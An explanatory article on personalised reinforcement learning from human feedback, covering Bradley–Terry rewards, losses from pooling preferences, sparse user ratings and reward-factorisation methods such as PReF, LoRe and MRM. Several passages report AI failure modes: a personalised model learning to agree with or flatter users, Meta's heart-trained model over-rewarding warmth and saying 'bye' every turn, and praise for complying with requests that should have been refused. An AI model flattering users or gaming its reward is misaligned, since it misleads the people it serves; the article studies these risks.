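# Personalised reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning a user profile from a few ratings, and the risk of filter bubbles

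## Learning from human ratings, and why one reward for everyone falls short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody first has to write a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer to a question about insomnia, but most people can pick the better of two answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups of researchers who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a system's goal from such preferences instead of from numerical scores.

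Standard RLHF combines many raters' judgements to produce one model for everybody, while personalised RLHF adapts the answers to a single user, often from ten or twenty ratings.

Language models need some training of this sort because their first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, only teaches them to continue a passage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been through that first stage, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Those later stages now include instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer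 format, then RLHF, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert describes RLHF's contribution as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People probably differ in the style they prefer.

### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. (A comparison here means a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is a different and noisier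 sort of rating.)

From these comparisons the team fitted a reward model: a language model with its word-predicting layer removed and a new layer in its place that outputs one number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. To connect that number with people's choices, most work in the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

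$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the rewards of two answers gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds, so if a person picks A nine times in ten, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding five points to every answer's reward would change none of these probabilities. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

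### From a reward to a policy

The language model that writes the answers is the policy, π. For each prompt x it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x), and the last stage of training raises the probability of answers with a high reward. Pushed too far, this goes wrong. The reward model is an approximation, and among all the strings of text a language model could produce there are some that score well and read badly. The trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point, π_ref:

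$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\cdot\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

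The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For each prompt x, dividing the right-hand side by a constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy π* is optimal because the objective can be rewritten in terms of it as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on the policy π, and it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π*.

The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. When β is large, the multiplier is close to one and the model barely changes. When β is small, even a modest difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability, so the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. An answer the starting model would never write still has zero probability, however high its reward, so training only reweights answers the model could already produce.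 In practice, training only approximates this optimum through many small updates.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so one can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is much simpler to run but keeps the same assumptions about how people choose.

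### What pooling loses

Everything so far has assumed a single reward r(x, y), as if one person had made all the comparisons. Take two answers to the same question, one short and one long, and a population in which 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. Suppose that every user is 90% consistent, choosing the preferred length nine times in ten. The pooled data then contain a choice for the short answer with probability

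0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and the reward gap that fits this is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Yet no user has a gap of 0.32. Each has a gap of 2.20, in favour of short answers for one group and of long answers for the other. A population of people with firm tastes has produced the same data as a single person who hardly cares. With an even split the gap would vanish altogether, which is the case that *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes for formal and casual answers: the pooled reward scores them about equally and satisfies neither user.

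What people then receive depends on β. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either answer, the formula for the optimum gives these shares of short answers:

| β | Pooled reward, all users | Own reward, user who prefers short | Own reward, user who prefers long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, the pool's slight preference for short answers leads the policy to give them almost every time, and the 40% who like long answers get one about once in 26 attempts. No value of β helps both groups, because both get their answers from the same policy.

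Scoring raters for reliability deals with noise but not with differences in taste. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a number for each rater's reliability, so that careless raters count for less. A positive multiplier can change the size of the gap but not its sign, and the users who like long answers are reliable raters whose gap has the opposite sign.

With more than two answers, a pooled reward can rank one answer first even though most users prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. Suppose that 60% of users rank a short answer first,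 a medium one second and a long one last, while 40% rank medium first, long second and short last. Ignoring noise, short beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. Medium beats short 40% of the time and long every time, for an average of 70%, so the pooled reward ranks medium first.

Choosing medium may be a sensible compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But medium wins only if the long answer is among the options. Without the long answer, which nobody ranked first, short wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn evenly from a fixed list. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays an objection by Dai and Fleisig that language models have no such list, because the possible answers are endless and the data change as the model does. So we can use the theorem to predict the kind of distortion, but not its size in a given chatbot.

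Pooled ratings can also reflect how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. When asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most say they would prefer something else. As an illustration, if 80% of users gain one unit of benefit when the assistant leaves the grant out and 20% lose ten, leaving it out does harm on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2). But if each rater picks the answer that is more useful to them, the comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one.

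Measuring how much real raters differ is harder than these examples suggest. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two random users in the short-and-long population would agree only 51% of the time, so the contractors were much more alike. But people with identical tastes who were each 84% consistent would also agree 73% of the time, so the agreement rate alone cannot separate noise from differences in taste. A better test is whether a reward model carries over to new people. Theirs was 72.4% accurate for the contractors it was trained on and 69.6% accurate for contractors held out of the training, so pooling the ratings seems to have done little harm in their case. However, OpenAI had screened the contractors who supplied the training data and given them detailed instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had aligned the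 model to a specific group of people. They suggested models that could adapt to the preferences of different groups as one way forward.

Evidence from the public points the other way, but it is weaker than it first appears. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and ranked the models separately for each user. They correlated each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They interpret this as strong evidence that a common ranking fails most users. But the average user had submitted 59 queries and there were 20 models to rank, which leaves about six appearances per model. Rankings made from so few votes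 would vary widely even if all 115 people had the same taste, and when two scoring methods disagree this much on the same votes, some of the measured divergence probably comes from the method. The true divergence could still be large, but these results are not enough to estimate it.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. One objection is that hundreds of millions of people use such models and seem content. Gârbacea answers that they have no personalised model to compare theirs with. That is fair, but the benefit of personalisation also remains unproven until people try both.

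### A reward that depends on the user

Personalisation replaces the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u is the user, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. In the short-and-long example, a reward of this kind recovers both gaps of 2.20 and predicts 90% of choices correctly, compared with 58% for the best pooled guess, which is "short" every time. However, the scores of different users have no common zero. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning such rewards from few comparisons, gives the example of one user whose rejected answer scores 100 and another whose chosen answer scores 1. Both rewards can be correct, because each only has to order the answers for its own user.

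Personalising the reward raises two concerns. A model fitted to one person's ratings may learn to agree with or praise them when it should correct them. Choosing answers to suit that person may also narrow the range of information and opinions they see, an effect known as a filter bubble.

The system also has to build u, the user profile or stored description of the person, from very little data. A common, simple form of reward model gives a weight to each number in the list that a language model uses to represent an answer. Liu and colleagues put the length of that list at 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, and twenty comparisons are too few to determine that many weights. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the choice between pooled and individual rewards as a trade-off between bias and variance.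 A pooled reward is systematically wrong about individuals, while a reward fitted only to one person's data can be distorted by a few noisy choices. They address this by assuming that people's rewards share a structure. The system uses everybody's comparisons to learn a short list of features on which answers differ, and then needs each person's own comparisons only to set a weight for each feature.

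## What a handful of ratings can reveal about a person

People give feedback on a chatbot's answers in several ways, and each provides different information. A comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows that the person found an answer good or bad enough to press a button. A written correction, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot, specifies what to change. Behaviour such as reading time or mouse movement indicates attention, and the system has to guess from that whether the person approved.

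Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, distinguish evaluative feedback, about how well a system is doing, from instructive feedback, about what it should do. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons are evaluative. A correction is usually instructive and so contains more detail, but the detail concerns one answer. Someone who wants the axis labelled on one plot may not care whether it is labelled on the next plot.

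Many papers also divide feedback into explicit and implicit. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* defines explicit feedback as what a user intentionally provides to improve the system, and implicit feedback as what the system gathers from the user's actions. But researchers have called heart reactions, written complaints and eye movements "implicit", so it helps to check what the users did.

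### Why a thumb is harder to use than a comparison

A thumb fits into the same mathematics as a comparison if the user's own standard takes the place of the second answer:

$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,u) - t_u\big)$$

Here t_u is the user's threshold, the reward at which they are as likely to press thumbs-up as thumbs-down. Suppose two users each give a short answer a reward of 1.1 and a long one −1.1, the same gap of 2.20 used earlier. They differ only in their thresholds.

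| | Lenient user (threshold −2) | Strict user (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up for a short answer | 96% | 29% |
| Thumbs up for a long answer | 71% | 4% |
| Picks the short answer in a comparison | 90% | 90% |

The lenient user approves of her less preferred kind of answer more than twice as often as the strict user approves of his favourite kind. A system therefore cannot infer from one thumbs-up on a long answer whether the person prefers long answers or approves of most answers. When a user compares answers A and B instead, the user's threshold t_u cancels, because (r_A − t_u) − (r_B − t_u) = r_A − r_B.

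Enough thumbs from the same person, on both short and long answers, would solve the problem, since the difference in log-odds between the first two rows is 2.20 for both users. But if the chatbot only writes long answers, thumbs cannot separate taste from leniency, however many there are. Comparisons avoid this because the user judges two answers against each other. The user's threshold may also drift. Lindner and El-Assady object that most models of human feedback are static, although people learn, tire and lose motivation as they use a system. A user whose standards rise will press thumbs-down more often, and the system will treat this as a dislike of its recent answers.

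A missing rating is ambiguous. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people can leave on its chatbot's messages. They labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a 0 could mean that the person disliked the message, was indifferent to it or never found the button, which appears after a long press. The same project trained a separate helpfulness model on paid annotators' comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry rule.

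Comparisons have drawbacks too. Users have to read two answers and pick one even if they find both useless, so the choice doesn't record the failure as a thumbs-down would.

### How few people rate

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) states that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It credits the figure to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), but neither paper measured it. In that passage, *DRIFT* cites only a 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells analysis of how people use language models. Nebuly's figure is less than 1% in the description of a talk, *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (AI Accelerator Institute, 2025). The number may be roughly right, but it seems to come from a vendor whose business depends on users rarely giving such feedback.

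*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who had each used an internal coding assistant more than ten times. They wrote about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the replies, covering 0.6% of messages and 2% of conversations. That is roughly half a rating per developer in nine weeks, so the average developer would need more than three years to supply ten. Hearts on Meta's chatbot are rarer still, at about 0.1% of messages, according to Han and colleagues.

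So for most people a system would have to ask for the ten or twenty ratings it needs. Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

People who volunteer ratings are probably unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, warns that its thumbs ratings come from a self-selected group who may mostly rate interactions that were notably helpful or bad. Wang and colleagues likewise say that raters often hold extreme opinions. These suspicions are reasonable, but neither paper compares raters with non-raters.

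### What people reveal without rating

Written reactions are far more common than thumbs. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched two public collections of chat logs. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena. Among the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange, they found feedback in 485 from WildChat and 454 from LMSYS. At Google, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages and found a signal in about 8% of all messages, more than 13 times as many as carried a thumb. That is an average of seven or eight signals per developer in nine weeks, which is nearly enough to learn a profile from.

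Most of these signals are complaints about failure. Nam and colleagues counted about seven negative messages for every positive one. In one of their examples, a developer demands that the assistant fix something that does not work. Almost anybody would send that message about broken code, so it reveals little about how this developer differs from others.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 of the public conversations by hand, message by message. They too found that negative feedback was frequent and praise rare. Praise was also awkward to learn from. In a wider sample, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found people congratulating the model for complying with requests it should have refused. They used a language model to detect feedback in this wider sample. When checked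 against the hand labels, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback and was correct on 61% of those it flagged, so the size of any such pattern is uncertain.

Training on this feedback has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues took conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction and trained a model to prefer its own new answer to the one the user had complained about. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. Another method, which treated answers that had satisfied users as the ones to imitate, lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. The praised answers came from older ChatGPT models and may have been worse than what the newer model could write unaided, so this result doesn't show that praise is useless for training.

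Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model use the user's complaint to rewrite unsatisfactory answers. Training on the rewrites helped on short questions written by researchers but not on WildBench. They also used a reward model to compare the rewrites with answers the same stronger model wrote from scratch. On the LMSYS data, the rewrites won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it was not. The original question alone left out much of what the user had asked for, so a general-purpose judge that sees only that question may underrate personalised answers.

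How people read answers can help predict which one they prefer, even if they write no feedback. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid workers question language models about topics of their choice while a website logged their mouse position and, through the webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. On 695 pairs of answers, reward models given only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A classifier using the recordings reached 64%. It relied mostly on how long people spent on each answer and how far down they read. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, largely because people have to scroll through long answers.

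These are real gains, but the classifier learned one rule for everybody, that people tend to linger on what they like. Adding the identities of the five most active workers did not improve the classifier. Reading time is also ambiguous, since a person may linger on an answer because it is confusing. The method also records people's hand and eye movements, which Chang and colleagues worry that companies will do without consent.

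### How much ten ratings can contain

The numbers in this part are an illustration. Suppose that a trait has two sides, such as preferring short or long answers, with half of all users on each side. Suppose also that a rating matches the user's settled taste 70% of the time, because people misread, hurry or react to something else. Knowing the trait for certain is worth one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. One rating supplies at most

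$$1 - H(0.7) = 1 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits},$$

where H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the rating is known. A signal that is right 64% of the time, like the mouse and gaze recordings, supplies about half as much, though it costs the user no effort.

A handful of ratings is enough to identify a single trait. If ten ratings all bear on that trait, a system that goes with the majority, and picks at random when they split evenly, identifies it correctly 90% of the time. With twenty ratings, it is right 97% of the time.

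But people differ in more than one way. If each of the ten ratings concerns a different trait, the system is right about each trait only 70% of the time, and the chance that it gets all ten right is below 3%. Ten traits with two possible values each make 1,024 kinds of user. Identifying which kind someone is takes 10 bits of information, and ten ratings provide at most 1.2. Reaching 90% accuracy on every trait would take a hundred ratings, which the average developer in Google's logs would need about 32 years to give.

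Even this assumes that the errors are independent. Ten ratings given in one sitting, in one mood, contain less information than ten spread over a month. The user study PRISM-X tested how consistent real users are with themselves.

The missing information has to come from other people. Suppose that 80% of users are known to prefer short answers. That fact provides 0.28 bits of information about a new user, more than two of that user's own ratings would. If the user's first rating favours a long answer, the chance that they really prefer long ones rises from 20% to 37%, so the best guess is still "short". A second rating in favour of a long answer raises the chance to 58%, and the best guess becomes "long".

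The system can also use data from other users to learn which traits go together. If the ten traits always came in one of two combinations, ten ratings on ten different traits would be exactly as informative as ten ratings on one, and the system would get all ten right 90% of the time instead of 3%. Real tastes are less predictable, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. The system can also get more out of each rating by choosing which answers to show, so that each comparison adds new information about the user.

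Predicting a person's preferences from other people's ratings works less well when that person has unusual tastes. Someone who likes short answers but otherwise shares the tastes of people who like long ones will get long answers until they have given enough ratings to outweigh everyone else's.

### One thumbs-up on a political answer

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. The chatbot replies in three friendly paragraphs, summarises the research correctly and concludes that a moderate rise destroys few jobs. The user, who supports a rise, gives the reply a thumbs-up.

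The user may have given that thumbs-up for the summary's accuracy, friendly tone, length or conclusion. The reward defined above is a weighted sum of these four features, so the system has to find four weights and a threshold from one observation. If all four explanations predict a thumbs-up equally well, the rating does not change their relative probabilities.

Whether the user was rewarding accuracy or agreement matters for the next question, which might be about rent control. If it was accuracy, the model should give them the evidence even where it is unwelcome, but if it was agreement, the model would earn another thumbs-up by taking their side.

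Meta's experience suggests what can happen when a system resolves this sort of ambiguity without guidance. Han and colleagues found that people tended to leave hearts on encouraging messages, on messages that closed a conversation pleasantly and on factual answers they took to be correct. The reward model learned to give warm messages and farewells high scores, but it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. When they gave it substantial weight in training, hearts rose by 28% in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, and the share of replies containing "bye" went from 0.7% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart, presumably because people leave hearts when a chat is ending anyway, and the training rewarded the word as if people wanted it. This happened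 even with 100,000 hearts to learn from, and ten ratings from one person leave much more room for such mistakes.

A well-chosen comparison can rule out some explanations for a user's rating. If two replies are equally long and warm but reach opposite conclusions, neither length nor tone can explain which one the user prefers. Ordinary conversation hardly ever produces such a pair, so somebody has to construct it. Even then, nobody can tell from the choice whether the user valued accuracy or agreement, because a person who is sure that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs will sincerely judge the reply with that conclusion to be more accurate. Asking for a reason would not help, since the user would answer "because it's correct" in either case. To separate the two, the system needs a check on the facts that does not come from the user.

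## A profile as weights on shared reward functions

In Park and colleagues' approach, a user profile can be as simple as a list of weights, one for each feature in a list that all users share. Researchers call this reward factorisation.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a system of this kind called PReF. It gives user u the reward

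$$r(x,y,u) = \lambda_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_{u,J}\,\phi_J(x,y)$$

Each φ is a base reward function that scores an answer y to a prompt x, and each λ is the user's weight for that score. A weight can be negative if the user dislikes what the function measures. The Bradley–Terry model applies to these rewards as before. PReF used eight base functions in one set of experiments and six in another.

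### Learning the base functions

The system learns the base functions from users' choices, without anyone specifying what the functions should measure. The choices are stored in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, containing a 1 where the user picked the first answer and a 0 where they picked the second. If two rows agree in most columns and a third is nearly their opposite, one score per pair, with a positive weight for the first two users and a negative weight for the third, will reproduce most of the table. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique, finds the J scores per pair and J weights per user that most closely reproduce the whole table.

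Those scores cover only the pairs in the table, so the next step is to train a small language model to predict them from the text of the prompt and answers. The last step adjusts this model and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This maximum-likelihood step could in principle be used alone, but because the weights and scores are multiplied together, training from a random start can settle on a poor solution. When the team left out the SVD, results varied much more from run to run.

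The table doesn't fully determine the base functions. Doubling every weight and halving every score leaves all the rewards unchanged, which is one reason PReF penalises large weights. A system might also learn "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth" instead of "detail" and "warmth". Someone with weights of 1.1 on "detail" and −0.7 on "warmth" would then have weights of 0.2 and 0.9 on the mixed functions, and every prediction would be the same. So a base function may not match any quality a person would recognise. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 look at the answers at either end of the main directions of variation, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Such labels could let users inspect their own profiles.

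A bigger practical problem is that the table needs many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer. PRISM, a public collection in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models, has no such overlap. The team therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o simulate about 110,000 of the participants' choices, based on their survey answers. A second dataset, Attributes, was simulated from the start. It has 84 users, each defined by two traits such as "concise" or "humorous", taken from seven pairs of opposites.

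### Ten ratings and two weights

Once the base functions are fixed, only a new user's weights are unknown, and fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression. Suppose there are two base functions, detail and warmth, and a user makes ten comparisons. In four, the answers are equally warm but one is a unit more detailed, and the user picks the more detailed answer three times. In the other six, the answers are equally detailed but one is a unit warmer, and the user picks the warmer answer twice.

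Each weight is then the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(3/1) = 1.10 for detail and ln(2/4) = −0.69 for warmth. If one answer has a unit more of both than another, the reward gap is 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, so the predicted chance that the user picks the more detailed, warmer answer is σ(0.41), or 60%.

Had the user picked the more detailed answer four times out of four, the regression would have no solution. The probability of those choices is σ(λ)⁴, which keeps rising towards one as λ grows, so the best weight is infinite. The system would conclude that this person will always take the more detailed answer, whatever else is wrong with it. PReF avoids this by subtracting a penalty, (β/2)λ², for each weight. With β = 1 the numbers become:

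| | No penalty | Penalty with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detail weight, 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Warmth weight, 2 of 6 | −0.69 | −0.40 |
| Predicted choice of the answer with more of both | 60% | 53% |
| Detail weight, 4 of 4 | infinite | 1.04 |

The penalty pulls predictions towards indifference, which is sensible because ten ratings are so little evidence. The usual rough formula for uncertainty in logistic regression gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 96% around that 60% prediction.

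*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises PReF and similar methods for keeping only the single best estimate of each weight. The system then treats the profile of a person whose choices are scattered over several styles as just as reliable as that of a person whose choices all favour one. The paper's method stores a spread as well as a best guess for each user. In training, it also shrinks a predicted reward gap when the base functions give different values for it. For example, if two equally weighted functions give gaps of 4.2 and 0.2, the average of 2.2 would normally mean a 90% preference, but the adjustment lowers this to 80%. The paper reports better accuracy than PReF on three benchmarks, two of them with real raters.

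### Choosing the next question

If the system can choose its questions, it should ask about the weight whose estimate is most uncertain. In a logistic regression, a comparison with predicted probability p adds information p(1 − p) about the weight it tests, so a question with a predictable answer adds little. In the example, the four detail comparisons add 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75 units and the six warmth comparisons add 6 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 1.33. The detail weight is less certain, so the eleventh question should offer two answers that differ in detail.

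With more base functions, PReF adds up the same quantity in a matrix:

$$H = \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^{\top} + \beta I$$

Here Δ_s is the list of differences between the two answers' base scores in comparison s. The next pair should have the differences Δ that maximise ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, among differences of equal overall size. PReF has the language model write that pair, steering the two answers towards opposite ends of the uncertain direction. In a simulation, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

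Asking questions can only reduce uncertainty about the user's weights on the base functions the system already has. In the minimum-wage example, the system needed to determine whether a user was rewarding accuracy or agreement. If no base function distinguishes the two, no sequence of questions will reveal which one the user is rewarding.

### Steering the answers

The last step is to produce answers that score well under the user's reward. Running the full RLHF procedure for each person would take far too much compute, so PReF leaves the language model unchanged and steers it during generation. The simplest version is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers, the user's reward function scores them and the user sees the top one. With a small open model, the team instead used a method that favours high-reward continuations as the model writes.

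On the simulated Attributes users, PReF's answers beat those of the unpersonalised model 77% of the time after five ratings, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. A rival method that represents the user as an embedding reached 78% after five ratings and stopped improving at 80%. A reward model trained on one user's ratings alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. But each simulated user has two traits drawn from seven pairs, so their tastes are low-dimensional by design. The results therefore show that PReF finds such a structure when it exists.

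Steering can also go wrong when the reward is poor. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), selecting answers with a perfect reward model improved personalisation substantially, but learned reward models fell far short of that. On one task, a reward model shared by all users did no better than picking at random. On another, writing product reviews, models trained separately for each user did worse than the shared one. The separate models had no base functions in common, so their failure is partly an argument for factorisation.

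### The test on real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and showed each of them two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 comparisons, chosen by the method just described, to learn the person's weights. The other 15 used randomly chosen prompts and compared GPT-4o's answer with a personalised one, and the volunteers did not know that anything had changed. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

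The interval excludes 50%, so the volunteers preferred the personalised answers. It is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, probably because the volunteers differed so much. Of the 25 people in the breakdown by person, some chose the personalised answer almost every time and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their base functions, learned from the simulated Attributes users, may have been no use for some people.

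We can't tell from this test whether the answers won because they were personal. Outsiders couldn't retrain GPT-4o for this purpose, so the team generated many revisions of its answer, each written to fit a random pair of traits, and picked the one that best matched the volunteer's weights. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. If most of them like answers a little plainer than GPT-4o writes them, a single plain revision for everybody might also have won 67% of the time. To rule this out, the team would have needed to test answers fitted to a different volunteer or to the group's average weights. The pilot is encouraging, but I wouldn't rely on it much.

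### LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This prevents infinite weights, but it also means that the user in the example, whose weight on warmth is −0.69, has no valid profile unless the system also learns a base function for coolness. An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, computes 4,096 numbers for each answer, and LoRe learns each base function as a weighted sum of those numbers.

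Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, replace PReF's starting point with a learned one. PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which represents a person with no preferences, and a typical user would be a better first guess. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), learns that first guess from the training users. For each user, it takes one small step from the shared weights to fit a few of that user's comparisons, and checks the result on the user's other comparisons. It then adjusts the shared weights and the base functions so that the same step would have worked better, with extra emphasis on users it predicts badly.

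Suppose the shared starting weight for detail is 0.8 and a new user picks the more detailed answer in all four comparisons. Each choice adds 1 − σ(0.8) = 0.31 to the gradient, which is the probability the model gave to the less detailed answer. With a step size of 0.25, a single step raises the weight by 0.25 × 4 × 0.31 = 0.31, to 1.11, so the weight stays finite even though every choice favoured detail.

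The table shows how accurately each method predicts new users' choices. Bose and colleagues did the original runs, and Cai and colleagues did the reruns. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and the table uses its most diverse setting. Reddit TLDR's users are paid workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | Pooled, original | LoRe, original | Pooled, rerun | LoRe, rerun | MRM, rerun |
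|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | – | – | – |
| Reddit TLDR | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| PRISM | about 4 in the original | 61.0% | 71.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, from about four comparisons per person, disappeared in the rerun. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, also could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. They report, from private correspondence with LoRe's creators, that a bug in the released data preparation had affected them. The PersonalLLM result has a different weakness. Its simulated users are built exactly as LoRe assumes people are, each as a mixture of ten reward models with non-negative weights that add up to one.

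MRM beats the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit TLDR. (Its best PRISM figure, 65.2%, uses a newer version of Skywork-Reward.) Most of its lead over LoRe comes from the learned starting point, since accuracy on PRISM falls back to 63.1% without it. Cai and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons per new user. Every method improved with more comparisons, though LoRe gained noticeably only once it had many, and MRM did best at every number. They measured only how well the models predict choices and did not generate any answers.

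### Whether tastes are low-dimensional

Reward factorisation relies on people's preferences differing along a few shared directions. On PRISM with simulated raters, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six base functions. With the real PRISM raters, Cai and colleagues found that a second base function helped slightly and that adding more made no noticeable difference.

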